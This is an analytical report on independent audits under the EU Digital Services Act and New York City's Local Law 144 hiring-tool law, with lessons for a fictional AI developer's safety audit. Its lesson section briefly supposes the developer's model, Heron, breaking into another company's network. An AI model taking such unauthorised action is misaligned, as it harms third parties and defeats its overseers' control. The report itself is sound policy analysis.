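X's first auditor was unusually critical, so X's audit documents show what happens when a platform disagrees with a finding. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024), dated August 27, gave X negative verdicts on two obligations that the Commission was already investigating in formal proceedings opened in December 2023. Article 34(2) requires a platform to assess how its design affects risks to society, and Article 35(1) requires it to reduce those risks.

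*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) traces these findings through the later reports. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but didn't produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X had counted this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and wanted it to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risk.

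X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) followed a month later. It should have set out a remedy, but X declined to carry out the recommendations on either article, arguing that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the obligations was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. This argument has some merit for the policy on borderline posts, because reasonable people could read the law differently. But it doesn't explain the missing assessment, which X could have handed over without waiting for a ruling.

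X then changed auditors. BDO (2025) examined the period from August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025, and gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation, so readers cannot tell from its verdicts whether X fixed the gaps FTI had found. X broke no rule by switching, and changing auditors can protect independence. But Albert found that only X and AliExpress had changed auditors among the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports. X also moved from a firm that judged obligations under investigation to one that could be expected not to judge them.

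Some implementation reports reject what the auditor recommended, but Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) addresses its auditor's recommendations article by article, including some on recommender systems and risk assessment. Recommendations on risk assessment tended to be mild in the first round of audits. The auditors of Google Search, Booking.com and AliExpress each asked for a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

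### Who the auditors were and how often they said no

Three accounting firms did 17 of the first 19 audits. EY did ten, Deloitte four and KPMG three. FTI, a consultancy, audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist firm, audited Wikipedia.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. KPMG has an interest in making the audits look useful, but the reports are public, so others can check its counts.

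| | First round, published 2024 | Second round, published 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Verdicts on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Nearly every platform received a negative overall opinion, even though it met most of its obligations. Only Stripchat, an adult site, received a fully positive opinion in the second round. Readers can learn very little from a negative overall opinion, because it could result from one late notification or a dozen serious failures.

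The fall in negative verdicts probably overstates the improvement. The percentages leave out obligations that auditors declined to judge, including many under investigation, where failures may be more likely. The second round also included four new services. X received nine negative verdicts from its previous auditor and none from its new one, BDO.

Some of the improvement may be real. For example, negative verdicts on whether platforms properly explain their decisions to restrict content fell from 26 to 5 percent. But negative verdicts rose from 15 to 43 percent on whether platforms promptly tell people what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision.

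In the first round, auditors often gave negative verdicts because a platform lacked working controls or adequate records, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). Some platforms had also set themselves benchmarks too ambiguous to test. In about 80 percent of their procedures, auditors examined individual cases instead of relying on the platform's controls alone. An AI developer whose controls are new should expect auditors to do the same.

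### Different verdicts on similar facts

No two firms audited the same platform in the same year, so nobody can directly measure how often auditors would agree. The few natural comparisons that exist give little reason to expect frequent agreement.

In the first round of audits, platforms had to cooperate with out-of-court dispute bodies, but the Commission hadn't yet published its list of those bodies. Zalando's auditor declined to give a conclusion on this obligation. Other auditors either left it out of the audit or passed the platform for having prepared as well as it could. Auditors therefore treated much the same situation in three different ways, and a reader who counted positive verdicts would think the platforms had behaved differently.

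Auditors also treated Commission investigations inconsistently. KPMG found that in the second round, X's auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although it had no negative verdict on any single obligation. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditor gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

Wikipedia's results are harder to interpret. It met all 77 applicable obligations in the first round, then had the highest share of negative verdicts in the second, apparently with the same auditor. Its practices may have worsened, or the auditor may have become stricter. KPMG's method may also exaggerate the change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one verdict per article of the law and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article.

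### What auditors declined to judge

The largest gap in the audits was in obligations that the Commission was investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 such obligations for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both firms were following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms. The group reasons that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

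*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds nothing in Article 37 that permits an auditor to withhold a conclusion because of an ongoing investigation. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access did not prevent it from reaching one. Holznagel's view is more persuasive because an auditor can always state what evidence it saw and what might change its conclusion, and FTI assessed the platform X despite the investigation.

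EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY largely used Meta's own definitions. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's threshold started at seven violations in a year, and the first penalty was a 24-hour block. EY reported this definition without saying whether it was strict enough. Publishing it was still useful because it showed regulators and critics what Facebook thought the law required.

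*Recommender systems* received the weakest scrutiny, considering how much of the DSA's purpose depends on them. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected documents and code to check that the company had described its main ranking factors correctly, but stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. In the second round, auditors gave no negative verdicts on the two articles about recommender systems. Those articles mainly require platforms to explain their ranking and offer an option without profiling, so a platform can comply with both and still promote harmful videos.

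Auditors also avoided the substance of risk assessments. They generally checked whether a platform had a process for assessing risks, and seldom whether its conclusions were right. These checks were narrower than what the DSA calls for, partly because the law requires reasonable assurance about very open-ended duties without providing benchmarks. Zornetta considers such assurance close to impossible for the platforms' transparency duties.

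The auditors also did little testing of their own. For one obligation, EY reported inspecting a submission to Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and confirming that a receipt arrived. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send many reports and observe how the platform handled them. Campaigners found that Facebook's option to turn off profiling didn't stay selected. Anyone with an account could have noticed this, but EY didn't mention it.

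### Did the verdicts affect enforcement?

The Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. It objected to X's blue checkmarks, its public database of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. X said it intended to challenge the decision in court (the Irish Examiner's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m*).

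FTI had found X compliant on researchers' access, but the Commission fined X over it anyway. FTI's most serious criticisms concerned risk assessment, which the Commission was still investigating when it issued the fine.

| Platform and subject | What the auditor concluded | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| X, researchers' access to data | Compliant (2024) | Included it in the €120 million fine |
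| X, risk assessment and mitigation | Negative (2024), no conclusion (2025) | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| AliExpress, risk assessment and mitigation | No conclusion (2024) | Fined AliExpress €550 million in 2026 over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| Booking.com, all obligations | 17 negative verdicts, the most in the first round (2024) | Had concluded no case against it by January 2026 |

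By January 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA, and 15 had led to investigations. It had concluded three cases by fining X and accepting binding commitments from TikTok and LinkedIn. The requests most often concerned risk assessment, which is also where auditors found it hardest to give a clear answer.

The public record does not clearly link bad audit opinions to enforcement, and good opinions have not protected platforms from it. Audits may still influence the Commission, which may read them closely without saying so. It opened the case against X before any audit existed, so audits could not have prompted that one. The effect of investigations on audits is easier to see, because an investigation often led the auditor to decline to reach a conclusion.

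In July 2026, after the fine, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the violations and gave the company six months to carry it out (Eunews (2026)). An independent external audit will check the changes, and X must implement any recommendations in full. This requirement is much stronger than that of the yearly audit, whose recommendations X could refuse. According to Tech Policy Press, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the plan "overall inadequate to address the infringement". The Commission accepted it only after clarifying key requirements.

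The third round suggests that an auditor can be firm about substance, even if the platform doesn't act on its findings. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push them towards less safe sites and threaten their privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, which also give auditors a definite standard to use.

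### Lessons for an AI safety audit

Suppose Tarn is drafting its contract for the Illinois audit. Tarn should avoid a clause in which the auditor declines to interpret the law. Illinois doesn't define "substantially complied", so an auditor with such a clause would have to ask Tarn what the phrase means. Tarn should instead have the auditor write down its own reading of each requirement before seeing the evidence, and publish that reading with the report.

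The contract should also bar the auditor from withholding a conclusion because an investigation is open, though the auditor can state which evidence it lacked. Otherwise, if Heron broke into another company's network and a regulator began investigating, the auditor might refuse to judge the controls that had failed.

Tarn could adopt the implementation report voluntarily. For each recommendation, it would name the person responsible, the deadline and the record that will prove completion, or explain why it rejected the recommendation. If Tarn later changes auditors, the new auditor should report on each recommendation still open. If Tarn replaces an auditor that criticized it, the regulator should read the old report alongside the new one.

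Other lessons from DSA audits apply less well to AI systems. A platform makes millions of similar decisions about posts, so an auditor can learn a lot from a sample. Tarn released nine versions of Heron, and the one the auditor skipped could be the dangerous one. Many DSA obligations are also routine, such as naming a contact point for the authorities, which helps explain why 79 percent of verdicts were positive. Only 32 percent of verdicts on the basic duty to assess risks were positive. An AI safety audit has fewer easy obligations to raise the share of positive verdicts.

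Outsiders can also catch some of what a platform's auditor misses, because they can use the app themselves. They can't try Tarn's unreleased models without its permission, so a superficial audit of one is more likely to go unnoticed. The Commission also took two years to fine X after opening proceedings against it. That delay may be tolerable for a defective advertising database, but it would be far too long for a model that was helping people make weapons.

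### ChatGPT's coming audit

These rules now cover an AI chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. Its search function had 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this function will be subject to risk assessments, independent audits and the other duties of the largest services. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply (Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Based on earlier designations, its first audit report will probably be due around the end of 2027 and published up to three months later.

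The audit's scope will be difficult to settle. If ChatGPT answers a teenager's question about self-harm partly from a web search and partly from its training, the auditor has to decide how much of the answer belongs to the search function. Google's latest risk assessments cover people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok, but X's assessment treated such images mostly as a problem of content made elsewhere. If OpenAI defines the scope as favourably to itself, its auditor will need to say whether it agrees.

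## New York City's hiring-algorithm audits: what happened when the rules were loose

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to set up third-party audits of AI systems, as Groves, Metcalf and colleagues note in *Auditing Work* (2024). Since July 2023, employers in the city have had to have any automated hiring tool the law covers independently audited each year for racial and sex bias. They only have to post a summary of the audit on their own websites, whereas large platforms in the EU have to send their audits to a regulator. The New York rules also leave employers a great deal of freedom over whether to post the summary at all.

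### What employers have to do

Large employers use these tools because they can't read every application. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the city that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in one year. The figures appear in its comment objecting to the delays the law would cause, published with the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

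Suppose Calder, a fictional insurance company in Manhattan, buys Sift, a program that picks which job applicants to interview. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), Calder must have a bias audit less than a year old for as long as it uses Sift, post the results on the jobs page of its website, and tell applicants who live in the city about Sift at least ten business days before using it. The rule doesn't require employers to offer any alternative to the tool, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions a right to "opt out" of it. Violations cost between $500 and $1,500 a day.

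New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Under the department's rule, an auditor isn't independent if it has helped use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. Including the vendor makes sense because it may lose more than Calder from a bad result.

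But New York City sets no competence test or waiting period for bias auditors, and it doesn't require them to register. Someone from the vendor's payroll department who had never worked on Sift could resign on Friday and start auditing it on Monday. Illinois, by contrast, will require AI safety auditors to have demonstrated competence, and California will make some auditors register.

### The impact ratio

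The audit's central measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose Sift picks 200 of 400 white applicants, or 50 percent, and 60 of 200 Black applicants, or 30 percent. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

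US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. This rule of thumb is called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so Calder can publish its 0.60, keep using Sift, and still comply with the law.

The ratio doesn't measure whether Sift picks people who can do the job, so a lottery would score close to 1.00 for any large group. The required audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't cover Calder's human recruiters, so an applicant who sees the 0.60 can't tell whether they would have treated her any better.

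For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference at the top. Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if Calder interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, then 7 percent of the men and 3 percent of the women get an interview. The ratio for interviews is 0.43.

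Another problem is that one person can substantially change the ratio for a small group. In the department's example audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. That figure is based on 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. If one more had, the ratio would have been 0.44. Auditors can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but it also means Native American applicants often can't find out how a tool treats them.

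### Employers decide whether the law covers them

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The study can't show that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use a hiring tool, or might use one that the law doesn't cover. It might also have paid for an audit and withheld the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts no audit is violating the law. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other jobs, such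 as those in warehouses or restaurants.

The uncertainty comes from the department's definition of a covered tool. Calder needs an audit only if it relies on Sift's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Calder could therefore give Sift 30 percent of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 31 percent and need no audit, while a competitor that reversed those numbers would need one for the same software. The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role. Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. People who knew how the city drafted the rules told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

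The search by Wright and colleagues covered only the law's first months. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Of the 25 reports they had from 2023, 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, although an employer that stopped using its tool wouldn't have needed one.

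Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53 percent of audits. These findings can both be right because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, and a typical audit report contains dozens of ratios. The nine low ratios could have been spread over most of the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues examined.

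Published audits may also look better than unpublished ones. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic categories. *Null Compliance* puts an employer's maximum fines for a year without an audit at $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, so a lawyer might well advise a client with bad results to risk the fines.

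### Auditors depend on data from the client

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some auditors declined to take part, and the large consulting firms weren't yet doing this work. The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

The vendor usually holds the data, but the law puts duties only on the employer. Auditors said confidentiality agreements kept them from records they needed, and one had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Some clients gave full access to their data only after the first results suggested a problem. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The rules also allow an audit to leave out some historical data, such as particular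 periods, if it discloses the choice. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Auditors said people in the industry often guess these from names, which Groves and colleagues say the city's rules forbid. One client had no data on sex, so it assumed half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. If the client assigned the sexes at random, the impact ratio would be near 1.00 even for a tool that favored one sex.

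The permitted approach is to leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83 percent of audits, and several left out far more people than they counted.

Missing demographic data can change the result. Suppose Sift picks 250 of 500 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and Sift rejected every one, women's selection rate would fall to 180 / 600, or 30 percent, and the ratio to 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80, though they acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to hold. If the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, 28 percent could have been below 0.80, which is still too many for a reader to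 trust a published ratio of 0.90.

Some audits contained no real applicants. The rule allows test data when there isn't enough historical data, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so the audit's ratios had no evident connection to how the tool treats people.

Auditors also varied in how independent they were. Some early audits came from another department of the employer's company, although the rule excludes the employer's employees. Some people who worked on audits also sold advice on fixing the problems. Several argued that working closely with a client produced better data and therefore a better audit. They may be right about the data, but an auditor who has advised a client on fixes ends up checking its own work.

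### A bad result has no set consequence

Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to fix or stop using a biased tool. Instead, applicants are supposed to read the audits and avoid biased employers, who will then demand better software. But the students in the Cornell study often couldn't find an audit in half an hour, even after an hour of training, and none of the audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

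The department that enforces the audit duty doesn't enforce the city's discrimination law; the Commission on Human Rights does. A ratio of 0.60 could help an applicant sue, but only if she finds it. Illinois has since addressed the harm more directly by changing its Human Rights Act, which has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

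### The Comptroller repeats the city's checks

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had relied on complaints, many of which were misdirected. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source, reports 12 test calls, and two real complaints in two years.

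Better call routing wouldn't have helped much, because applicants who get a standard rejection email usually don't know whether software made the decision. Even applicants who do know can't see how much weight the employer gave the software.

The department had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody has ruled on those 17, and some may turn out to be lawful, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. According to the Comptroller, the department's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. There is no similar comparison for the EU's platform audits.

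The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help with the coverage problem, because an inspector could watch a recruiter use Sift and see whether anyone overrides it.

The department has also changed since the audit. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and it has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI in October 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now. DCI Consulting's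 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also tells employers to expect stronger enforcement, though DCI sells these audits and gains if employers believe it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025, and it is unclear whether the department has fined anyone since.

### "The first pancake"

The law's defenders don't claim it worked well. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues called it the first pancake, which always comes out badly, and said "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better".

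No law required audits of hiring tools before 2023, and by late 2024 at least 11 firms had published audits. Some clients wrote down for the first time what their AI systems did, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Researchers could expose the audits' weaknesses only because the law had made employers publish them.

But the defence justifies starting with a simple audit, not leaving a known gap in the rules. Civil-society groups warned the city before it adopted the final rules that the definition of a covered tool would let employers declare themselves exempt. The city could have required every employer that uses hiring software to register it while auditors were still working out their methods.

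### What a developer can avoid

A developer preparing for an AI safety audit can avoid some of these faults without waiting for better rules. Tarn, for example, could do so as follows.

| Fault in New York City | What Tarn can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The employer decides whether the law covers it | List every model it sells or uses internally, give reasons for leaving any out of the audit, and let the auditor check the list | Tarn might leave a model off the list |
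| The measure is narrow | Agree on several measures before testing, and let the auditor add others | Some harms have no good measure yet |
| The client supplies the data | Let the auditor draw samples from the original logs and report how many records are missing | Tarn still runs the logging system |
| A bad result has no set consequence | State in its safety framework what it will do at each result, before it sees any | Tarn can rewrite the framework |
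| Enforcement waits for complaints | Publish the report by a fixed date, keep old reports online, and send the regulator the full text | Tarn can't make the regulator read it |

Tarn has most control over scope and publication. It has less control over data if it depends on a supplier, as Calder does with Sift, so it should put the auditor's right of access in the supply contract before it pays. Before the audit begins, it should also commit to publishing the report, because the employers who kept their reports private could wait to see the results before deciding whether to publish.

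Tarn can do least about enforcement. Employers who posted an honest audit in 2023 took on a legal risk that competitors who posted nothing avoided, and for at least two years the city gave them little reason to think those competitors would be penalized.
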